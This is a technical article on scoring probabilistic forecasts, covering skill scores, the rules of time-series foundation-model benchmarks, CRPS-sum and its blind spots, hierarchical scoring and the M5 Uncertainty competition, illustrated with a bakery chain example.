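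The effect can be large on a single forecast. Suppose again that the forecaster believes store A has probability 0.6 of selling at least 100 loaves, and that the reference forecast gives this event probability 0.8. The reference's Brier score is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. If the forecaster states probability p, the expected ratio of its Brier score to the reference's is 15(1 − p)² + 0.625p². Stating its actual belief, p = 0.6, gives a ratio of 2.625, but the minimum is 0.6, at p = 0.96. The forecaster's errors count sixteen times as much when the event happens, because the reference's score is sixteen times smaller in that case.

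Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier skill score is asymptotically proper, meaning that the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Gneiting and Raftery, who cite this result, think similar arguments may apply to skill scores based on other proper rules. They reject Mason's 2004 claim that the Brier skill score is proper, not just asymptotically so, saying it rests on unjustified approximations.

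The geometric mean removes the baseline from the comparison, along with the incentive the baseline creates, but it can create another incentive. Suppose an evaluator took the geometric mean of Brier scores over single days. A forecaster who always states a probability of 1 would score 0 on every day the event happens, and one such day would make the whole average 0, the best possible score. Benchmarks avoid this by taking the arithmetic mean over all forecasts in a task and using the geometric mean only across tasks. This leaves a slight advantage for forecasts whose task scores depend more on luck, which shrinks as the number of independent outcomes in a task grows.

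Some benchmark tasks have few independent outcomes. *fev-bench* uses up to 20 evaluation windows for datasets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for those with 10 to 2,000, and only one for larger datasets. In a single window, a shock that affects all the series can change the baseline's score on the whole task. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) holds out the last tenth of each dataset for testing. Its 22 series sampled every ten seconds have about 8,800 observations each, so the test data has room for only about one window at the longest horizon, 900 steps. A relative score computed from one window is noisy, because its numerator and denominator both depend on what happened in that window. This is a more practical worry than a hedging strategy aimed at such a task, which is possible in theory.

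### The rules of current benchmarks

The table sets out the rules of four benchmarks of time-series foundation models.

| Benchmark | Scores within a task | Combination across tasks | What the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | CRPS in the form of WQL, and MASE | Ratio to seasonal naive, geometric mean; average rank | Accuracy on the largest series of each dataset |
| *fev-bench* | SQL and MASE | Ratio to seasonal naive, geometric mean, stated as a skill score; win rate | Accuracy on small and large series alike |
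| LiveHouse-TS | RMSE on standardised series, MAPE, CRPS from quantiles | Average rank, win rate, Elo rating | Placing well on each dataset, by any margin |
| TimesX | MASE | Geometric mean | The same proportional gain on any task |

GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 23 datasets because it counts each combination of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon as a separate task. For many datasets it adds a medium horizon ten times the short one and a long horizon fifteen times the short one, so a dataset with all three counts three times in the average. fev-bench avoids this by giving each dataset a single realistic horizon, such as 30 days for daily retail sales.

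GIFT-Eval's rules have also changed. The 2024 paper measured point forecasts with MAPE, while Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EIDOS*, describe a protocol that uses MASE and CRPS, each divided by seasonal naive's score and combined with a geometric mean. They add the average rank to guard against outliers.

Aksu and colleagues compute a model's average rank by ordering all the models by CRPS on each task and averaging that model's positions. On the four sales tasks, TFT, a neural forecaster trained separately on each dataset, had the best relative CRPS, 0.364, but an average rank of 8.00. The foundation model TimesFM had a relative CRPS of 0.365 and an average rank of 2.75. Since their relative scores were nearly equal, TFT must have made up for its worse ranks with a large margin on at least one task.

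The win rate carries the same information as the average rank. It is the share of all comparisons, over every task and every other model, in which a model has the lower error, with ties counted as half. A model's rank on a task is one plus the number of models that beat it, so with M models

average rank = 1 + (M − 1) × (1 − win rate).

LiveHouse-TS compares 12 models. Wen and colleagues report a CRPS win rate of 0.88 for Moirai-2.0. By this formula, that is an average rank of 2.3, which matches the figure in their table.

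Neither measure takes any account of margins, and both change when someone adds a model to the comparison. The skill score avoids both problems, which is why *fev-bench* reports it beside the win rate. Three mid-table models show how far the two can diverge under SQL:

| Model | Win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |

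Ranking the models by win rate reverses their order by skill score. TabPFN-TS beats other models less often but reduces the error more on average. It is also one of the few models in the comparison that can use covariates (additional inputs such as holidays or planned promotions), which probably give it large gains on the tasks that have them. A team with such data should look at the skill score, while a team choosing a model for many ordinary series might prefer the one that wins more often.

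The rule for missing results also affects the average. If a model crashes on a task, *fev-bench* gives it seasonal naive's score, a relative score of 1, so a crash hurts its average less than a forecast worse than the baseline would. If a model's developers report that they trained it on a task's data, the benchmark replaces the result with the score of another model, Chronos-Bolt. Moirai-2.0's developers reported such overlap on 28% of the tasks, so more than a quarter of the results in its average are Chronos-Bolt's. The benchmark's developers chose substitution because dropping the tasks for only one model would mean scoring models on different sets of tasks. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

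Models join LiveHouse-TS at different times, and Wen and colleagues score each one only on outcomes that appear after it joined, so the models are often scored on different tasks. To compare them, the benchmark offers leaderboards over fixed periods and a ranking that compares each pair of models only on the tasks both forecast. The main table averages each model's rank over the 10 of 17 datasets that had no gaps in the data. These datasets have equal weight, so a change of one place on one dataset moves a model's average rank by 0.1. Because ranks have no units, the benchmark can combine results for wave heights and cryptocurrency prices without a baseline.

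LiveHouse-TS also reports Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a win against a strong opponent counts for more. The *fev-bench* paper proves that ratings fitted to all the comparisons at once rank models the same way as win rates, as long as every model has forecast every task. The Elo ratings in LiveHouse-TS do not match that ranking. When models are scored by MAPE, TimesFM-2.5 is second by average rank but fifth by Elo rating. This is probably because ordinary Elo ratings change after every comparison, so they depend on the order of the comparisons.

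TimesX, the benchmark that pairs series with text, takes the geometric mean of scores without dividing them by a baseline's. Liu and colleagues replaced the text in an older benchmark with their own descriptions and kept the numbers, language model and prompt unchanged. The geometric mean of the MASE over nine datasets fell from 0.906 to 0.840, or 7.3%. Dividing each MASE by seasonal naive's would have given the same 7.3%, because the baseline cancels in the ratio of the two means.

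In *TIMERSI*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report normalised MASE and CRPS over the TIME benchmark's 98 tasks, where lower is better. When every task has equal weight, the mix of datasets determines how much each domain counts towards the average. According to a count in the *fev-bench* paper, 30 of TIME's 50 datasets concern nature or economics, while 66 of *fev-bench*'s 96 concern energy, cloud computing or retail. When the *fev-bench* developers gave every domain in their own benchmark the same total weight, the model ranking stayed nearly the same.

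Comparing results across these benchmarks requires converting between skill scores and relative errors. *TIMERSI* presents a system in which a coding agent improves how a forecasting model is applied. The system raises the SQL skill score of TimesFM 3.0 on *fev-bench* from 48.98% to 51.24%. This gain of 2.26 percentage points corresponds to a 4.4% reduction in relative error, from 0.510 to 0.488. Each additional point of skill is a larger percentage reduction in error when the model is already closer to a perfect score.

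Skill scores also depend on the baseline. *WhatIf-Bench* uses the skill score and win rate from *fev-bench*, but its baseline repeats the last observed value instead of the value from one season earlier. For a shop with strong weekly patterns, yesterday's sales are usually a worse guide than sales from the same day last week, so the same model would get a higher skill score against the last-value baseline. The order of the models would not change, but a 40% skill score on one benchmark is not comparable to 40% on the other.

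## Scoring the total with CRPS-sum

The number of loaves the bakery should bake depends on how the stores' sales move together, which per-series CRPS doesn't measure. CRPS-sum adds up the stores' sales and then scores the forecast of their total.

### From joint samples to one score

Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes*, introduced the score to test a neural network that forecasts up to 2,000 related series together. For one time step, the procedure is:

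1. Draw samples from the joint forecast. Each sample contains one value for every series.
2. Add up the values within each sample, which gives one total per sample.
3. Compute the CRPS of these totals against the observed total.

The final score is the average over time steps and evaluation windows:

$$\text{CRPS-sum}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{CRPS}\Big(F_{\Sigma,t},\ \sum_i y_{i,t}\Big),$$

where F with subscripts Σ and t is the forecast distribution of the total at time t. Any way of estimating CRPS works in step 3, with its usual bias. Salinas and colleagues drew 400 samples and used ten quantiles of the totals. Fewer samples would have done, since going from 100 to 600 lowered their model's per-series CRPS only from 0.272 to 0.271. *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors* (2024) draws 100, repeats the whole evaluation ten times to measure the noise,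 and reports per-series CRPS beside CRPS-sum.

Suppose the three stores sell 110, 55 and 35 loaves, 200 in total. The co-moving forecast has totals of 145, 155, 180, 210 and 210. They lie 28 loaves from 200 on average, and the plain sample formula subtracts 370/25 = 14.8 for the distances between the totals, so the CRPS-sum is 13.2 loaves. The offsetting forecast has totals between 175 and 185 and scores 18.4, which is worse. If the stores had sold 180 loaves, the offsetting forecast would have scored better, with 0.4 against 9.2.

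### Adding the samples in the wrong order

Step 2 works only if each sample still holds the values that the model drew together. Software often saves each store's samples in sorted order, or forecasts each store in a separate call. In both cases, adding up the first values, then the second values and so on gives totals from the wrong distribution.

| How the samples are added | Co-moving, 200 sold | Offsetting, 200 sold | Co-moving, 180 sold | Offsetting, 180 sold |
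|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each scenario (correct) | 13.2 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| After sorting each store's values | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| All combinations of the stores' values | 12.0 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Both wrong methods give the two forecasts the same score because they remove the only difference between them, which is how the stores vary together. Sorting pairs every store's worst day with every other store's worst day, as if the stores always rose and fell together. Drawing each store separately treats the stores as independent.

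Adding up quantiles is the same mistake as sorting. Hu and Kang (2026) consider two stores in *Coherence is not enough*. Demand at the stores is independent and averages 40 and 60 units. The stores' 95th percentiles add up to 154.88, but the 95th percentile of their total is 140.72. The gap can be much larger on real data. In 28 rounds of forecasts of Australian tourism, Hu and Kang compared the 95th percentile of the added-up national distribution with the sum of the individual series' 95th percentiles. The median difference was 159.9% of the width of the national 90% prediction interval.

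Both shortcuts can be deliberate modelling choices. *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (2018) combines forecasts made separately for different levels of a hierarchy. It describes stacking the samples in their original order, which assumes that the levels are independent, and ranking them first, which it says should work well when dependence is high. When used to compute CRPS-sum, however, either shortcut replaces the model's joint forecast with one based on the evaluator's assumption about dependence.

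Published descriptions of CRPS-sum can also be misleading. *Probabilistic Learning of Multivariate Time Series with Temporal Irregularity* (2023) describes it as aggregating the distribution functions of the individual variables and comparing the result with the sum of the observed values. Taken literally, this doesn't work, because adding the three stores' distribution functions gives a function that rises to 3 instead of 1, and averaging them gives the distribution of sales at a store picked at random, about 60 loaves, instead of the total of 180.

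A model that gives only quantiles or a separate distribution for each store has no CRPS-sum until someone supplies the dependence. One remedy is a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation* (2025) uses a copula to forecast the output of a fleet of solar plants:

- It draws one correlated normal value per plant, using correlations estimated from past data.
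- It converts each value to a probability between 0 and 1 and looks up that quantile in the plant's own forecast.
- It adds up the plants within each draw.

The forecasts for the individual plants stay the same. A CRPS-sum computed this way depends on both those forecasts and the correlation estimate, so a poor score could come from either.

Salinas and colleagues point out that one of their baselines, a single recurrent network that reads all the series at once, can produce correlated samples even with independent noise. If the sampled sales at store A are high on Monday, the network uses that in Tuesday's forecast for every store. Evaluators therefore need to keep each sample together over the whole horizon, whatever the noise assumption.

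### Why the score is proper but not strictly proper

Write G for the distribution that the stores' sales really follow, and F and G with the subscript Σ for the distributions of the total under F and G. If sales follow G, the observed total follows the total's distribution under G. The penalty for a wrong forecast under ordinary CRPS is the integrated squared distance between the two distribution functions, so

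$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\big[\text{CRPS-sum}(F,Y)\big]-\mathbb E_{Y\sim G}\big[\text{CRPS-sum}(G,Y)\big]=\int\big(F_\Sigma(x)-G_\Sigma(x)\big)^2dx\;\ge\;0.$$

The difference is never negative, so CRPS-sum is proper. It is zero for every forecast that has the right distribution of the total, so CRPS-sum is not strictly proper.

The 2019 paper did not prove this. The supplement to *Normalizing Kalman Filters for Multivariate Time Series Analysis* (de Bézenac, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2020) contains a proof, with the sign flipped so that higher scores are better. The proof works for any function that turns the outcomes into one number, because its only step is to replace the distribution of the outcomes with the distribution of that number.

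Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*. If the forecast and the outcome are transformed in the same way and then compared using a proper score, the result is also a proper score. It is strictly proper if the original score is strictly proper and the transformation never maps two different outcomes to the same result. Addition doesn't meet this condition, since sales of 110, 55 and 35 loaves have the same total as sales of 100, 60 and 40.

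This rule lets the chain design a score for almost any quantity it cares about, such as the highest sales at any store or the share of stores that sell more than 100 loaves. Per-series CRPS is a special case where the transformation picks out one store, and threshold-weighted CRPS for a single tail is another where the transformation is censoring. Pic and colleagues also show that a weighted sum of proper scores is proper if no weight is negative, so the chain can combine several of these scores.

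### Errors that cancel

Suppose the co-moving forecast is the truth, and a second forecaster copies it but adds 30 loaves to store A and takes 30 from store B in every scenario. The totals do not change, so the second forecast gets the same CRPS-sum as the truth on every possible day. When the stores sell 110, 55 and 35, both have a CRPS-sum of 13.2, but the second forecast's CRPS is 12 instead of 6 for store A and 31 instead of 3 for store B. A manager who followed it would bake the right number of loaves but send 30 of them to the wrong store. A forecast that gave all the chain's sales to store A would also match the truth on CRPS-sum.

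*Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* describes the extreme case of two series where one is always the negative of the other, so their total is always 0. If each follows a standard normal distribution, a forecast of exactly 0 for both has a CRPS-sum of 0, the best possible. Its expected per-series CRPS is 0.798, against 0.564 for the true distribution.

Reporting per-series CRPS beside CRPS-sum reveals these errors, but some errors affect neither score. For example, suppose stores A, B and C have jointly normal sales, each with variance 1, and that A and B have a correlation of 0.6 while C is independent of both. A forecaster who believes that B and C are the correlated pair still has the right distribution for each store and for the total, so both scores are, on average, as good as those of the true distribution. But if one van supplies only A and B, the forecaster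 predicts a standard deviation of 1.41 for its load, when the true value is 1.79.

### How much a wrong correlation costs

For normal totals, the size of the penalty has a simple formula. Let the true total have mean 0 and standard deviation S, and let the forecast have mean 0 and standard deviation s. The difference between a draw from the forecast and the outcome is normal with variance s² + S², and a normal variable with mean 0 and variance v has a mean absolute value of √(2v/π). The term that the distance formula subtracts is s/√π, as for any normal forecast, so

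$$\mathbb E[\text{CRPS-sum}]=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{s^2+S^2}-\frac{s}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

A perfect forecast has s = S and scores S/√π, or 0.564S. If r = s/S, the ratio of any forecast's score to the perfect forecast's score is √(2(1 + r²)) − r.

The table applies this to a forecaster who predicts each series' distribution correctly but assumes the series are independent. Each series has variance 1, and all pairs have the same correlation.

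| Series | True correlation | True spread of total, S | Forecast spread, s | CRPS-sum worse than perfect by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.90 | 1.41 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 22.8% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 71.1 | 10 | 28.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 104.8 | 31.6 | 17.6% |

The per-series CRPS is 0.564 in all four cases, exactly as for the perfect forecast.

With two series, the penalty for the same error in the correlation is twelve times as large when the true correlation is negative as when it is positive. Positive correlation can at most double the variance of the total compared with independence, so a forecast that assumes independence is never much too narrow, and its penalty cannot exceed 2.5%. Negative correlation can shrink the true spread towards zero, which leaves that forecast far too wide. *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* reports the same asymmetry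 in its simulations. CRPS-sum is therefore a weak test of correlation forecasts for two or three stores that share the same weather, because they tend to be positively correlated.

With many series, even tiny correlations add up. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of stores would be almost impossible to notice, but across 1,000 stores it more than triples the spread of the total. Even so, a forecast that is too narrow can score at most 41% worse than the correct one, which is the penalty for stating the exact mean with no spread, but there is no limit on the penalty for a forecast that is too wide.

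Near r = 1, the penalty is about (r − 1)²/4, so getting the spread of the total wrong by 10% raises the score by only about a quarter of one per cent.

An experiment with artificial data can be used to check the formula against trained models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FaCoDiff*, present a model that turns random noise into forecasts and can correlate the noise across series. They generated 32 series with shared shocks that push half of them up and the other half down by the same amount, so the shocks cancel in the total. The shocks made up 25% of each series' variance in one state of the system and 60% in the other, and the two states were equally common. A forecaster who assumes the series are independent overstates the spread of the total, and by the formula a perfect forecaster would score about 3% lower. The model with correlated noise scored 1.5% lower than the version without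 it in one design and 2.7% lower in the other. Both gains are below 3%, as expected from a model that had to learn the correlations from 537 training examples.

### Shared bias also moves the score

CRPS-sum is very sensitive to small errors that all the series share, although it is often described as a test of whether a model has learned how the series move together. If a forecaster puts each of 100 independent series with standard deviation 1 too high by 0.1, the per-series CRPS rises by only 0.5%. But the errors add up to 10 in the total, which is one standard deviation of the total, so the CRPS-sum rises by 48%. One model can therefore have a much better CRPS-sum than another without describing the dependence any better.

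Shuffling the samples separates the two explanations. For each series, Li and colleagues randomly renumbered their model's 100 samples, using the same new order over the whole horizon. Each series kept the same sampled paths, so its own CRPS and any bias could not change. Shuffling removed only the pairing between series. The CRPS of the total rose by 24% for 137 solar plants and by 4% for 21 weather variables, so the original pairing held real information.

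The shuffling test gives better evidence about dependence than a comparison of two trained models, and an evaluator who already has the samples can run it in seconds. On the solar data, the model with correlated noise had a 22% lower score for the total than an otherwise matching model without it. But its per-series CRPS was also 3% lower, so some of the 22% could come from better forecasts of the individual plants.

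### Why the scores for totals look so good

Evaluators usually divide CRPS-sum by the average size of the total, just as they divide per-series CRPS by the average size of the outcomes. The formula in Salinas and colleagues' paper has no divisor, but their scores must include one, because their model scores 0.024 on the electricity use of 370 customers even though its typical error for a single customer is in the hundreds.

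The normalised CRPS-sum is usually the smaller of the two scores because errors at different series partly cancel. When the forecast is the true distribution, its expected CRPS is half the mean distance between two independent draws. The distance between two totals is never more than the sum of the distances between their parts:

$$\Big|\sum_i (X_i-X_i')\Big|\;\le\;\sum_i|X_i-X_i'|.$$

The expected CRPS-sum of a perfect forecast is therefore at most the sum of its expected per-series scores. If no outcome is negative and the per-series scores are normalised over all series together, both scores have the same divisor, so the inequality also holds for the normalised scores. For n normal series with the same mean and spread and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the normalised CRPS-sum is √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ) times the normalised per-series CRPS. With 100 series, this factor is 0.10 if they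 are independent, 0.33 at a correlation of 0.1 and 0.71 at 0.5.

Suppose the chain opens 100 independent kiosks that each sell 10 loaves a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The best possible score is 0.226 per series and 0.0226 for the total. A CRPS-sum of 0.03 is therefore 33% worse than the best possible, while a per-series score of 0.23 is only 2% worse, even though 0.03 is the much lower score. The model from 2019 shows the usual pattern on Wikipedia page views, scoring 0.236 per series and 0.086 for the total. We cannot tell from these two scores alone whether it forecasts the individual series or the total more skilfully.

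CRPS-sum values are not comparable across datasets. Going from 100 independent kiosks to 10,000 would cut the best possible score to a tenth, even though each kiosk is as hard to predict as before. Readers need a baseline's CRPS-sum on the same data to judge whether a score is good.

The inequality holds on average for a perfect forecast, but it can fail for a flawed forecast or on a single day. On the day the bakery sold 200 loaves, the three stores' CRPS values were 6, 3 and 3, a sum of 12. Both joint forecasts scored worse on the total, at 13.2 and 18.4. If some series can be negative, the divisors also differ, because gains and losses cancel in the total but not in the sum of absolute values. The normalised score then becomes very large when the total is close to zero.

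### Large series dominate

CRPS-sum scores the total number of loaves sold, so a store's influence on the score depends on how much its sales, and the errors in forecasting them, can change that total. Suppose the supermarket's daily sales have a mean of 1,000 loaves and a standard deviation of 100, while the kiosk's have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. If sales are normal and independent, forecasting the supermarket's sales 10% too low raises the expected CRPS-sum by 48%, while forecasting that the kiosk will sell nothing raises it by about 0.5%.

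This is common in practice. Salinas and colleagues note that in online retail, most items sell a few units a year and a few popular ones sell thousands a day. An unweighted total over such a catalogue mostly reflects the bestsellers. Small series can still matter if there are many of them and they rise and fall together. If the sales of 1,000 kiosks had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their total would have a standard deviation of about 2,830 loaves, far more than the supermarket's 100.

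Evaluators can rescale per-series scores after computing them, but with CRPS-sum they have to rescale the series before adding them, because the total cannot be separated back into its parts. Li and colleagues subtract each series' training mean and divide by its training standard deviation, then sum the results and standardise the total in the same way. This gives each series a similar influence on the total. The score stays proper because the constants come from past data.

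A sum of standardised sales, however, is no longer a physical total, so forecasting it would not tell the bakery how many loaves to bake. Meaningful weights are better when they exist. If a loaf costs twice as much at the supermarket as at the kiosk, multiplying each shop's sales by its price and adding the results gives a forecast of the chain's revenue. The score stays proper for any fixed set of prices.

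### When the total is what the user needs

CRPS-sum is easiest to justify when someone will act on the total, as the bakery does when planning its baking and the solar operator does when promising electricity. Pic and colleagues give the example of rainfall over a river basin, where the total can determine the flood risk. If a forecast puts a storm one valley too far east, scores for single locations penalise it twice, once where the rain fell and once where it was wrongly forecast. A score for the basin's total does not penalise this error, which is right if all the water ends up in the same river.

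Researchers report CRPS-sum on some datasets whose total nobody needs. The six datasets in the 2019 paper include the electricity use of 370 customers, whose total matters to their supplier, and the exchange rates of eight currencies against the US dollar. The sum of those eight rates is not the value of anything, and it would change if someone quoted yen per dollar instead of dollars per yen. On data like the exchange rates, CRPS-sum is at best an indirect check on the joint forecast. The energy and variogram scores, which use all the series without adding them up, check it more directly.

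A good forecast of the total is not enough when the user also has to divide it. Hu and Kang return to their two stores and suppose the combined stock is fixed at 85 units. They compare six ways of splitting it, including averages, adjustments of the original forecasts and an even split. The first store gets between 27.5 and 51.1 units, depending on the split. Although all six splits add up to 85, the expected cost of lost sales and leftover stock is 61% higher for the worst than for the best. To divide the stock well, the chain needs good forecasts for each store, and it should score them separately.

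CRPS-sum adds up the series at each time step, scores each total, and averages the scores over time. It therefore doesn't measure whether a forecast captures dependence between days, such as a bad Monday tending to come before a bad Tuesday. If the bakery orders flour once a week, it needs the distribution of the whole week's sales. To score that forecast, the evaluator can add up all stores and all seven days within each sample and compare the result with the week's actual sales using CRPS. The same proof shows that this score is proper. Each evaluation window then gives one score instead of seven, so the chain needs more weeks of data to tell two forecasters apart.

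## Scoring every level of a hierarchy

The bread chain makes decisions at several levels. It orders flour for the whole chain, loads one van for stores A and B in the town and another for store C in the village, and fills the shelves of each store. Series that add up like this form a hierarchy. CRPS-sum scores only the top level. An evaluator who cares about all the decisions computes CRPS at every level and then has to combine the results.

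### Forecasts that have to add up

A summing matrix of zeros and ones shows which stores go into which series:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{chain}\\ \text{town}\\ \text{village}\\ A\\ B\\ C\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}A\\ B\\ C\end{pmatrix}$$

When the stores sell 110, 55 and 35 loaves, the matrix gives 200 for the chain, 165 for the town and 35 for the village. Actual sales always add up this way, but separate forecasts usually do not. If one model forecasts 190 loaves for the chain while others forecast 100, 50 and 30 for the stores, the store forecasts total only 180, and a bakery that follows the chain forecast bakes ten loaves with no store to send them to.

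Forecasts that obey the matrix are coherent. For a probabilistic forecast, every scenario must add up, so the chain's distribution must be the distribution of the sum of its stores. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) states the rule that a coherent forecast gives positive probability only to values that satisfy the constraints. Forecasts can have matching means and still be incoherent. A chain forecast of 170, 175, 180, 185 or 190 loaves, all equally likely, has a mean of 180, the same as the co-moving scenarios. But the totals of those scenarios run from 145 to 210, so the two forecasts are incoherent.

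Older methods get coherence by forecasting only one level, as *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series* (2026) explains. Bottom-up forecasting adds up the stores and gives 180. Top-down forecasting splits the chain's 190 by past shares, which gives 105.6, 52.8 and 31.7. Middle-out forecasting starts from a level in between, such as the areas. Reconciliation forecasts every level and then adjusts all the forecasts so that they add up. With the chain and the three stores, the smallest adjustment by least squares lowers the chain by 2.5 loaves to 187.5 and raises each store by 2.5. The widely used MinT method chooses the adjustment that minimises the total variance of the errors.

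Research on hierarchies long dealt only with mean forecasts. In *Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series*, Ben Taieb, Taylor and Hyndman (2017) set out to extend it to probability distributions. The software described in *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026) reconciles distributions either with a formula for normal forecasts or sample by sample. Conditioning instead starts from a joint distribution over all the separate forecasts and keeps only the combinations that add up across levels.

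### From level scores to one number

The usual procedure is:

1. Add up the stores within each sample to get samples for every series in the hierarchy.
2. Compute the CRPS of each series.
3. Divide it by a scale taken from past data.
4. Average within each level, then over the levels.

We compare two forecasts for the day on which the stores sell 110, 55 and 35 loaves. The first is the offsetting forecast. The second, the shifted forecast, is the co-moving forecast with five loaves moved from B to A in every scenario.

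| Series | Past average sales | CRPS, shifted | CRPS, offsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 180 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Town (A + B) | 150 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| Village (C) | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Store A | 100 | 5 | 6 |
| Store B | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Store C | 30 | 3 | 3 |

Dividing each CRPS by past average sales and averaging in three ways gives:

| Weights | Shifted | Offsetting | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every series | 0.0848 | 0.0821 | Offsetting |
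| Equal for every level, and for series within a level | 0.0820 | 0.0870 | Shifted |
| In proportion to past sales | 0.0741 | 0.0815 | Shifted |

The shifted forecast is better for the chain and the town, and the offsetting one is much better for store B. When every series counts equally, the chain gets only a sixth of the weight. Weighting each series by its past sales gives every level the same total weight, because each loaf sold is counted once at each level.

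All three averages are proper, because a weighted sum of proper scores stays proper as long as no weight is negative and the evaluator fixes the weights in advance. If the weights depend on the outcome, the average is no longer proper. For example, if the evaluator multiplies the market stall's CRPS each day by that day's sales, 50 loaves on wet days and 150 on dry days, the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating a 0.25 probability of rain when the true probability is 0.5, because errors on dry days count three times as much.

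Propriety does not determine which weights to use. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) weights the levels by their importance for decisions. The bakery, for example, might weight the store level heavily if most of its waste occurs there.

Scoring the middle levels can reveal errors that both per-series CRPS and CRPS-sum miss. For example, the forecaster who assumed B and C were the correlated pair, instead of A and B, gets the town's distribution wrong. The penalty at the town level is only 1.2%, so the error would take many days to notice.

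Scoring every level does not test coherence, because CRPS scores each series separately. Incoherent forecasts can have the best CRPS at every level and still lead the bakery to bake ten loaves too many.

### Two benchmarks of coherent neural forecasts

*End-to-End Learning of Coherent Probabilistic Forecasts for Hierarchical Time Series* (Rangapuram, Werner and colleagues, 2021) builds reconciliation into a neural network. The network draws a value for every series, then moves each sample to the nearest set of values that adds up, much as in the least-squares example. Training covers both steps. Amazon's *New take on hierarchical time series forecasting improves accuracy* reports that the method did 8% worse than one baseline on one dataset and 13% to 44% better on three others.

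Single figures like these don't show where the gains arise. In *CLOVER*, Négiar, Olivares and colleagues (2023) re-ran the method, which they call HierE2E, and compared it with their own network and with ARIMA, a classical statistical model fitted to each series. At each level, they divided the summed CRPS by the summed outcomes.

| Dataset and level | CLOVER | HierE2E | ARIMA, added up from the bottom | ARIMA, not reconciled |
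|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic, total | 0.0026 | 0.0183 | 0.0468 | 0.0376 |
| Road traffic, 200 bottom series | 0.0587 | 0.0974 | 0.1463 | 0.1665 |
| Australian tourism, total | 0.0292 | 0.0842 | 0.0622 | 0.0263 |
| Australian tourism, 304 bottom series | 0.2591 | 0.2615 | 0.2698 | 0.2834 |
| Wikipedia views, total | 0.0823 | 0.1007 | 0.1630 | 0.1981 |
| Wikipedia views, 150 bottom series | 0.4231 | 0.4307 | 0.4339 | 0.6708 |

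The relative differences between methods are largest at the top level. On tourism, HierE2E's score is 2.9 times CLOVER's for the total but only 1% higher at the bottom. The ranking also changes with the level. ARIMA without reconciliation has the best score for total tourism and the worst at the bottom, although its lead over CLOVER at the top is within the noise. HierE2E is 3% better than the added-up ARIMA forecasts at the bottom but 35% worse at the top.

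The overall score is the plain average of the level scores, but the lower levels contribute much more to it, because errors partly cancel when series are added together while the divisor stays the same. For CLOVER on road traffic, the bottom level contributes 86% of the overall score. Négiar and colleagues prefer the bottom level as an indicator of accuracy because the upper levels contain so few series.

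Forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States show a similar split without any reconciliation. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, which uses a quantile-based score related to CRPS, 11 of 22 teams beat a simple baseline for the whole country, seven beat it for the states, and only six beat it for both.

### The M5 Uncertainty competition

The largest public test is the M5 Uncertainty competition of 2020, which Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) describe in *The M5 uncertainty competition*. Teams forecast 28 days of Walmart sales for 42,840 series at 12 levels. Level 1 is total sales, and level 12 has 30,490 series, one for each of 3,049 products in each of ten stores. For every series and day, teams submitted nine quantiles: the median and both ends of the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals.

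The organisers scored them with the weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL):

$$\mathrm{WSPL}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\text{mean pinball loss of series } i}{\text{mean absolute day-to-day change of series } i},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{\text{dollar sales of series } i}{\text{total dollar sales}}.$$

The numerator averages over the nine quantiles and 28 days. The denominator covers past data, starting from the first day with any sales, as *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) specifies. The weights come from the last 28 days before the test, so they are fixed in advance. Each level gets a twelfth of the weight, so the single series at level 1 counts as much as all 30,490 at level 12 combined.

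WSPL is related to CRPS but does not approximate it. Four of its nine quantiles are the ends of the 95% and 99% intervals, where a good forecast has a small loss. For a correct standard normal forecast, twice the average pinball loss over all nine quantiles is 0.373, compared with a CRPS of 0.564.

The winning team, Everyday Low SPLices, scored 0.154. De Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, came sixth of 909 with 0.162 but had the best score at level 12. Their model simulates each product's sales in each store, and they added up the simulations for levels 10 and 11 as if stores were independent. They fitted separate models for levels 1 to 9, so their forecasts need not add up across the hierarchy. They improved on exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent data more weight, by 42% at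 level 1, 2% at level 10 and 12% at level 12.

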